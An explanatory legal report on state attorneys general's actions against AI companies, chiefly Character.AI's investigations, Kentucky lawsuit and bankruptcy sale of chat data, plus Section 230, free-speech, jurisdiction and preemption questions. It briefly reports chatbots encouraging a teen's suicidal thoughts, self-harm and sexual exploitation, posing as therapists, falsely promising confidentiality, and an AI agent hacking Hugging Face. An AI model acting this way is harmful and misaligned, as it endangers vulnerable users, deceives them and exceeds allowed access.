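Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, including celebrities, cartoon figures and invented therapists. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded its maker, Character Technologies, in 2021. Several states began investigating after a 2024 wrongful death lawsuit over Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had become attached to one of the chatbots. The suit alleged that the chatbot drew him into a sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts.

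According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states later told a court that they had found possible violations, including chatbots that posed as licensed professionals, sexual and violent content shown to minors, and misleading statements about safety. New York's attorney general tested the product for 50 hours with accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15 and counted 669 harmful interactions, according to Ryan's *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats*. The company disputed the attorney general's account of its safety practices. New York's test, like the watchdog group's test of ChatGPT, does not measure what an ordinary child would see.

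The company and the states negotiated over terms to fix these problems but did not reach an agreement. In November 2025, while under investigation, the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats. This was a bigger concession than many regulators get from a lawsuit, but it was voluntary, so the company or a later owner could reverse it.

### Kentucky's lawsuit

On 8 January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and both founders. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls it the first state action against an AI chatbot. According to Kilpatrick's *Kentucky Enforcement Action Against Character .AI*, Coleman makes five claims:

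- unfair, deceptive and dangerous practices
- unfair collection and exploitation of children's data
- violation of the state's data protection act, which had taken effect a week earlier
- violation of other privacy protections in Kentucky's statutes and constitution
- unjust enrichment, meaning that the company unfairly kept money it had made at others' expense

Coleman contrasts the company's promise that children's safety was a "top priority" with chats about sex, drugs and self-harm. He also tries to show that the founders knew the risks. He says in Kentucky's complaint that Google had declined, because of safety concerns, to release LaMDA, a conversational model both founders worked on. Shazeer said in a 2023 interview that he had wanted to build Character.AI and "launch as fast as we can". That remark is evidence of haste, but it doesn't show what he knew about the danger to children.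 A February 2022 research paper on LaMDA may be more useful to Kentucky. The state says both founders endorsed safety objectives in the paper but had not met them when they launched Character.AI seven months later.

Coleman also argues that the ban on open-ended chats for minors did not work. He says children could get around it with a false birthdate, and that Stories, a feature still open to them, included violent and explicitly romantic plots. The company replied that it had gone much further than the law required and had been talking to Coleman's office for months, according to the Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026).

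Kentucky is seeking a court order against further deception, $2,000 per count, and disgorgement. It released the unredacted complaint in October. The allegations remain unproven.

### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but a state can usually continue a case that enforces its regulatory powers. Kentucky could therefore still seek an injunction, though it would achieve little if the company no longer owned the chatbot. To collect a penalty from the company, Kentucky would have to seek payment alongside the other creditors. The founders are not bankrupt, so Kentucky's claims against them may now be worth more.

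Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia notified the court that any sale would have to address safety and privacy, and they listed nine conditions for a buyer. Their notice was not a formal objection. In *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, Rijo (2026) reports that the company's standard contract for bidders included none of the nine. The judge had already indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the bidding rules.

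The states did better on privacy. If a bankrupt company wants to sell personal information in a way that conflicts with its privacy policy, a judge must appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent reviewer who advises the court. Character.AI's policy allowed it to disclose data when selling company assets, but another notice on its website read "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". One of its chatbots also told a user that anything shared would stay "just between you and me", according to Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

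On 17 November, the judge ordered the appointment of an ombudsman. Alaska's attorney general credited the states for the order, although the U.S. Trustee, a federal official who monitors bankruptcies, had also objected to the sale. Sullivan (2026) reports in *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy* that the judge chose the company's proposal for the ombudsman's duties over a broader one from the states.

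Three days later, 42 attorneys general formally objected to the proposed sale. The sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The lead bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when the company selected it. Its proposed contract named no investors and did not require it to honor users' requests to delete their data, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*.

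The states' main legal argument was that bankruptcy does not suspend state law. They relied on a federal statute that requires a bankrupt company to manage its property in accordance with state law, as Athrappully (2026) explains in *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information*. The company could reply that the statute applies to running a business, not selling one. But if the sale conflicts with the company's privacy policy, the judge can approve it only after finding that nobody has shown it would break other laws. This gives the states grounds to object under their own privacy statutes and under federal limits on sharing the data of children under 13.

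The judge nevertheless approved Smirks and Pangs as the lead bidder, according to KALW's *Bonta, others, sue to stop AI company from selling private conversations* (2026). The company then won the auction with $24.7 million in cash, up from an opening bid of $10 million. Other consideration brings the total to more than $32 million. The venture fund Octave is backing the buyer. In a separate sale, Disney would pay $20 million for a license to some of the technology and for certain legal claims.

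The table compares the states' main requests with the terms announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

| What the states wanted | Announced result |
|---|---|
| No sale of minors' chats | The buyer does not get accounts of users under 18 or their data |
| No sale of other sensitive chats, such as those about mental health or suicide | Adults' chat histories go to the buyer with the platform |
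| A chance for all users to delete their data before a sale | Not mentioned |
| No training of AI models on chats beyond what users validly agreed to | Not mentioned |
| Age checks that do not rely only on a stated birthdate | No specific term; the buyer says it will maintain Character.AI's safety standards |
| Removal of characters that claim to be doctors, therapists or lawyers | No specific term |

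The exclusion of minors' accounts is the most important concession. The company did not say why it excluded them, but the states had asked it to less than two weeks earlier. How well the exclusion protects children depends on whether Character.AI knows which users are minors. The states say the company lacked adequate age checks from 2022 through 2025 and probably recorded many children as adults. If they are right, some children's chats would still go to the buyer.

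In early December, the judge could still add conditions to the sale or refuse to approve it. The judge had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to close the sale by the end of the month. On 3 December, the states and the ombudsman asked to delay the hearing by seven days, according to Geoghegan (2026) in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*.

### Why the states had less leverage than over OpenAI

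OpenAI and Character.AI each needed a transaction to go through, which gave the states something to bargain with. OpenAI had to satisfy two attorneys general who could sue on behalf of its charity. Character.AI had to satisfy a bankruptcy judge, whom the 42 attorneys general could only try to persuade. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, was one of the 42, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Character Technologies is also a Delaware corporation, but because there was no charity for Jennings to protect, she had no more say over the sale than the other 41.

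Delay put pressure on OpenAI to make concessions, but Character.AI was running out of money, and a long delay could have left creditors with less and users with no service. A bankruptcy judge has to take those risks seriously, which makes it harder for states to hold up a sale until a buyer accepts their terms.

xAI needed no one's approval for anything connected with Grok's images, so the states could only threaten to sue. Their advantage was a clearer legal rule. Bonta could tell xAI to stop producing illegal images, whereas he had to negotiate with OpenAI over what a mission to benefit humanity required. But a rule against certain images does not affect who runs a company or how it tests its next model, both of which were part of the OpenAI negotiations.

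If the Character.AI sale closes, Smirks and Pangs will have to obey consumer protection statutes and the new companion chatbot laws. It could still lift the voluntary ban on open-ended chats for minors where no law requires one, and states that objected would have to build a case against the new owner.

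## Limits set by federal law and free speech

When a state sues an AI company, the company can argue that federal law or the Constitution blocks the case even if all the state's allegations are true. It can invoke Section 230, the First Amendment, the limits on a state's power beyond its borders, or preemption (the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law). Few judges have applied any of these to chatbots, so most of the guidance comes from cases against social media companies.

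### Section 230 and a chatbot's own words

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider", as Reason quotes it. If someone defames a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue that person but not Meta. The statute also overrides inconsistent state laws, so it limits attorneys general as well as private plaintiffs.

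Section 230 protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information provided by "another" content provider. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. When ChatGPT writes a diet plan, no other person has written those sentences. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that Section 230 does not apply because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT's output. OpenAI, however, argued that Section 230 blocks the Raine family's claims (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*).

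The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* makes a case for extending Section 230's protection to generative AI. It draws on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Twitter was not liable for a terrorist attack even though its algorithm had recommended extremist posts, partly because the algorithm treated all content alike. A chatbot company could similarly argue that its model only processes a user's prompt and text that other people wrote. But *Taamneh* was about what counts as aiding terrorism and did not interpret Section 230. A chatbot also writes new sentences, whereas Twitter's algorithm recommended posts that users had already written.

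In March 2026, a federal court ruled on a Section 230 defense in *Bouck v. Meta*. The plaintiffs had lost money after seeing fraudulent investment advertisements on Meta's platforms and alleged that Meta's AI tool had generated some of the false text and images. According to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), the court rejected the defense because Meta had created the language, even though the scammers supplied the idea. In a related case, *Suddeth*, the court accepted the defense because the plaintiffs had objected to how Meta spread the advertisements. By this reasoning, Section 230 might protect a chatbot company when its chatbot copies a web page word for word, but not when it writes something new.

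The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost, because the court later found that federal securities law preempted their claims. A state that defeats a Section 230 defense can also lose if another federal law preempts its claims. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 when AI tools allegedly helped create unlawful content, at least early in a case.

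States have also avoided Section 230 by suing over a product's design. In February 2026, a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the state's suit over TikTok's allegedly addictive features, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). In August, a New Mexico judge held that Section 230 does not protect Meta's product design, algorithms and engagement features, according to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*. Section 230 should protect OpenAI less than it protects TikTok and Meta, because users wrote most of the content on those two companies' platforms.

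### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. It prevents the government from restricting speech without a strong justification, and this limit also applies to courts when they order a company to pay damages or change its product. The best-known ruling on chatbots came in the lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, the 14-year-old Character.AI user. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued for product liability, wrongful death, and violations of Florida's consumer protection statute, which the state later used against OpenAI.

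In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Character Technologies asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that its chatbot's words were protected speech. Judge Anne Conway addressed the argument in three steps in her 21 May ruling.

The judge first asked whose rights were at stake. A chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights, but people have a right to receive speech. She let the company assert its users' rights, as the Supreme Court once let a beer vendor assert the rights of young men whom Oklahoma had barred from buying beer.

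Conway then considered whether the output was speech. The company compared its chatbots to video game characters, and courts protect video games as speech. Conway replied that the company had not explained how chatbot output is expressive in the way video games are. She relied on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who questioned whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform leaves an AI tool to decide which posts are hateful. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.’s output is speech" at that stage, which left the question open.

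Finally, Conway distinguished the app's design from the ideas it expressed. Courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, so a novel's plot usually cannot be the basis for a product liability claim. But Garcia also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway let the product liability claims proceed as far as they concerned such features.

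Critics attacked the second step. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that the ruling is wrong because chatbots communicate with people in words. The free speech group FIRE contends in *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem* that developers make expressive choices when they select training data, adjust a model and filter its replies. That is a good answer to Barrett's question, since people at the company do shape what the chatbot writes. But it is an awkward argument for a company to make after a death, because the more the company claims a reply as its own expression, the harder it is to blame the user or an unpredictable machine.

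No appeals court reviewed the ruling. A defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia, according to Khaleej Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut, starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (2026). Other judges can follow Conway's reasoning but are not required to.

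The next ruling may come from another federal court in Florida, where families of the victims of the Florida State University shooting are suing OpenAI. One widow has told the court that the First Amendment cannot shield the company's conduct (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the amended suits, according to a 25 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

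### Which state claims free speech threatens

Even if a chatbot's output is speech, a state can sue over the company's advertising. In February 2026, Kentucky judge Kathryn Gabhart let the state's case against TikTok proceed because the First Amendment does not protect "false or misleading commercial speech", according to WKYU's *Kentucky TikTok lawsuit calling app harmful to teens can move forward* (2026). The same reasoning would cover a false claim that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers.

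Claims about design fall in between. On 9 June, a California judge refused to overturn a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the app's content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal. On 5 August, federal judge Edward Davila declined to block a California law that restricts addictive feeds for children, reasoning that the feeds reflect users' interests and do not express the platforms' views.

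That reasoning is harder to apply to a chatbot. An age check or a usage limit is separate from what the chatbot writes, but a state order to make the chatbot less flattering would change both a design feature and the chatbot's words.

The free speech risk is greatest when a state tries to control the content of conversations. California's SB 1119 will require reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from using "excessive praise or flattery" with minors. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) asks how a developer could tell when praise becomes excessive. It relies on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), where the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. California can reply that a chatbot, unlike a game that tells every player a similar story, can respond to one child's distress for months. No court appears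 to have ruled on the new law, whose main requirements take effect in July 2027.

FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* also warns that liability for ordinary answers would lead chatbot developers to block useful ones about health or home repair. A federal appeals court had a similar concern in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), where two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide that identified a poisonous species as safe. The court refused to hold the publisher liable, partly because liability might stop authors from writing about anything dangerous. But FIRE accepts that companions and agents may need different treatment from a chatbot that just supplies information.

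False statements about a person get less free speech protection. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the commentator Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over AI-generated claims that he had committed serious crimes, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026). A court can therefore treat a chatbot's words much like a person's and still hold the company responsible for them.

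The table shows how well each defense is likely to work against different kinds of state claim.

| What the state objects to | Example | Section 230 | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's advertising | "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | Very weak, because the company wrote it | Weak if the statement misleads |
| The product's design | No effective age check | Weak | Uncertain until appeals courts rule |
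| The chatbot's words | Flattery, or claims to have feelings | Weak if the words are new | Strongest |
| An agent's actions | Breaking into Hugging Face | Very weak | Very weak, because hacking is not speech |

### Safety disclosures as compelled speech

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require a business to include factual, uncontroversial information in its advertising if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. A notice that a chatbot is not human should easily pass this test.

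Florida's request is riskier. Its motion asks the court to require OpenAI to warn that ChatGPT is "unsafe, unreliable, and inaccurate", according to WLRN. OpenAI disputes that description, and most ChatGPT users probably would too. A narrower warning, such as that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, would be easier to defend because OpenAI has said this itself. The size of a warning also matters. In 2019, a federal appeals court blocked a San Francisco rule that would have required a health warning to fill a fifth of each soda advertisement.

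Whether states can require AI companies to publish safety frameworks is a harder free speech question. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the same appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. In another 2024 case, it objected to a law requiring online services to assess and report the risk of children seeing harmful content.

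An AI company could argue that SB 53 likewise requires it to give opinions about catastrophic risk. California's best reply is that the two earlier laws concerned what people could read online, while SB 53 concerns dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. The state can also point out that developers write their own frameworks and need not adopt the government's view. Requiring test results and incident reports is easier to defend than requiring predictions, because the results and reports are mostly factual.

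### How far one state can reach

A state court needs authority, or jurisdiction, over a defendant to decide a case. It usually has it when the defendant sells to the state's residents. Gabhart found that Kentucky's courts had jurisdiction over TikTok because the company did business with hundreds of thousands of people in the state and the alleged harm happened there. OpenAI is in a similar position in states where many people use ChatGPT.

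Executives can object to jurisdiction more easily than companies can. In *Garcia*, the mother conceded that neither Florida's jurisdiction statute nor the Constitution's due process clause authorized jurisdiction over Character.AI's founders. She argued instead that the company was their alter ego, meaning they controlled it so completely that the court should treat them as one. Florida's theory against Altman is that he personally directed conduct affecting its residents. This avoids the difficult alter ego argument but requires evidence of what he did.

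A state cannot regulate the whole country, even if it has authority over the company. The Supreme Court has read the Constitution's commerce clause to limit state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden other states' trade. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), however, the Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though most of the pigs were raised in other states. A state can therefore set conditions on what companies sell within its borders, and a company may choose to meet those conditions everywhere.

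Florida's motion asks the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors, but only in Florida. It also asks the court to stop OpenAI from developing any model without outside approval, which would control work in California, including work on models that no Floridian ever uses. Florida can argue that a dangerous model could harm its residents wherever OpenAI builds it, but a limit on sales in Florida would intrude less on other states.

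Penalties raise the same issue. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Alabama could not punish a carmaker in order to change its lawful conduct in other states. A state seeking a penalty for each misled user should therefore count only its own residents. California has fewer of these problems in its suit over testing because OpenAI is based there.

### Why an executive order cannot preempt state law

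Preemption usually comes from Congress. For example, Congress expressly prohibited states from regulating airline prices, routes and services, and it restricted their power to set emission limits for new vehicles, according to Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. Even without an express ban, federal law overrides state law if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress intended. Federal agencies can also preempt state law, but only with authority from Congress.

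On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard — not 50 discordant state ones", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. An executive order directs federal officials, so it can't repeal a state statute or stop an attorney general from suing. The order directed the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force that could challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department would identify laws it considered too burdensome, and a judge would decide whether each law the task force challenged was valid.

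U.S. Attorney General Pam Bondi created the Justice Department's AI task force on 9 January 2026. In her memo, she said it would challenge state laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise illegal, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. Without a federal AI statute, the task force has little to base a preemption claim on. The interstate commerce argument has also been harder to win since the Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said in MS NOW's *Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI* that the president has "no free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws without action by Congress.

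The memo made challenging state AI laws the task force's "sole responsibility", according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). Most of the attorneys general's cases rest on general consumer protection, nuisance or charity law rather than AI laws. There is no public record of a court striking down a state AI law at the task force's request. In July, a federal proposal aimed at state AI laws singled out a Colorado ban on "algorithmic discrimination" that the state had already repealed, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

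Attorneys general have also opposed preemption by federal agencies. A bipartisan group of 23 told the Federal Communications Commission that it had no statutory authority to preempt state AI laws and should leave the question to Congress, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Bipartisan AGs Urge FCC To Refrain From Preempting State AI Laws* (2026).

By November, the Justice Department had also set up a task force on AI misuse. The task force will coordinate the department's own criminal and civil enforcement (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Federal enforcement of this kind does not displace state law.

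### Bills in Congress

Trump issued his order after Congress repeatedly declined to restrict state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Supporters tried again with the annual defense bill that December and failed. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, then introduced a bill to block the use of federal funds to carry out the order.

In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, proposed a compromise in a draft bill. It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, but would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. These federal requirements would replace some of the state duties the bill suspends.

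Congress had not enacted a general AI statute by early December 2026. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027. That makes a moratorium on state AI laws without federal safety rules less likely, especially since Republican states such as Florida also want to regulate AI companies. But Trump can veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him. Passing a law will probably require a bargain in which companies accept federal duties and states give up some authority.

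### What a federal statute could take away

The effect of any such bargain would depend heavily on its wording. The airline law preempts state laws "relating to" prices, routes and services. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that this phrase stopped attorneys general from using consumer protection statutes against misleading fare advertisements. A similarly broad AI statute could end cases like Florida's, even if Congress mainly meant to preempt laws like SB 53.

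The Court later limited the airline law's effect on contracts. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), it let customers sue an airline for breaking its own agreement, because the airline had accepted that duty voluntarily. California could make a similar argument for enforcing its memorandum with the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI might reply that a promise made to a regulator to avoid a lawsuit is not an ordinary contract.

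The table compares a narrow ban, worded like the June draft, with one as broad as the airline law. The predictions assume that Congress adds no exceptions.

| State power | Ban on laws "targeting the development of AI models" | Ban on laws "relating to" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable supervision | Survives | Probably survives, with disputes over control of model releases |
| California's MOU with OpenAI | Probably survives | Uncertain |
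| Consumer protection suits over advertising | Survive | Could end |
| Nuisance suits over testing | Probably survive, but orders that dictate development methods are at risk | Could end |
| Safety framework laws in California, New York and Illinois | Probably suspended | End |
| Companion chatbot laws | Mostly survive, because they cover use | End |

Congress could also let states sue AI companies but restrict the states' power to subpoena them. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court let New York's attorney general sue national banks to enforce valid state law but not issue investigative subpoenas to them, because federal law reserved such supervision for federal officials. A similar rule for AI companies would seriously weaken state oversight, since the best evidence about testing is in the companies' files.

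### The White House accord and the federal inquiry

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a safety accord. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for internal controls on a model's abilities and behavior, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the work. Under the accord, companies should also ensure that their models don't hack other systems in unintended ways.

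Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text left open the possibility of turning the steps into law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical blog post, notes that the text uses "should" throughout and has no deadlines, named auditors or penalties, and argues that the companies already did most of what they promised.

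The accord cannot preempt state law, and it could help the states. If a company advertised that it followed the accord but had no outside auditor, an attorney general could sue for deception. California could also cite the clause on hacking as evidence that OpenAI considers containment a reasonable expectation. But OpenAI signed the accord two months after the Hugging Face attack, so its signature is weak evidence of what the company knew beforehand.

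The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has more power over AI companies than the accord's signatories have over one another. On 30 September, it disclosed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to AI Central, the inquiry covers how the companies contain their agents and disclose incidents, and the FTC plans to demand documents and testimony from executives and from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An FTC investigation doesn't prevent states from running their own, and states can also work with the FTC, as they did on the Equifax data breach.

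### Fifty sets of rules or one

Companies and attorneys general agree on more than their court filings suggest. On 24 September, a bipartisan coalition of 26 attorneys general, led by Letitia James of New York, asked Congress to regulate AI immediately. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) says they wanted federal oversight of safety testing, public findings after incidents, and safety leaders free from pressure to maximize profit. Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) reports that they also asked for international coordination on the pace of development. In the letter, they cited OpenAI's own request for mandatory national rules, according to Infobae's *Una coalición de fiscales estatales de EEUU pide al Congreso una regulación* (2026).

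The attorneys general and OpenAI disagree about what power states should keep. The attorneys general want Congress to prohibit preemption and let states enforce both federal and state protections. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it wants policies "that apply to the entire AI industry—not just one company".

The industry's best argument is that a developer trains one model for the whole country. If each state could dictate how that model is trained, the strictest state would set national policy for people who never voted for its officials. A small company would also struggle to follow dozens of state laws, and at least 38 states already have some law on AI. Conflicting court orders over testing would be even harder to follow.

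But the present rules are less fragmented than one might expect from the number. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are so alike that a company can satisfy all three by meeting the strictest terms among them, and their main duties don't apply to small companies. None of the three requires a state's approval to release a model, although Trump warned of companies needing "50 different approvals from 50 different states". Consumer protection statutes vary in detail, but a company that describes its product honestly has little trouble following all of them.

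The states also have a strong argument about timing. Eight of them sued OpenAI without waiting for federal AI rules, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). If Congress removed state powers before federal rules took effect, mainly the voluntary accord and the FTC would be left to hold companies accountable. The argument would be weaker if Congress passed adequate rules and funded an agency to enforce them.

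Congress could set one national standard and let attorneys general enforce it, as it did for children's online privacy. Companies would then have a single set of duties, and enforcement would not depend on one federal agency's priorities. Under the privacy law, however, a state cannot sue a company for a violation while the FTC is suing it for the same violation. Under a similar rule for AI, a weak federal case could prevent a state with better evidence from suing.
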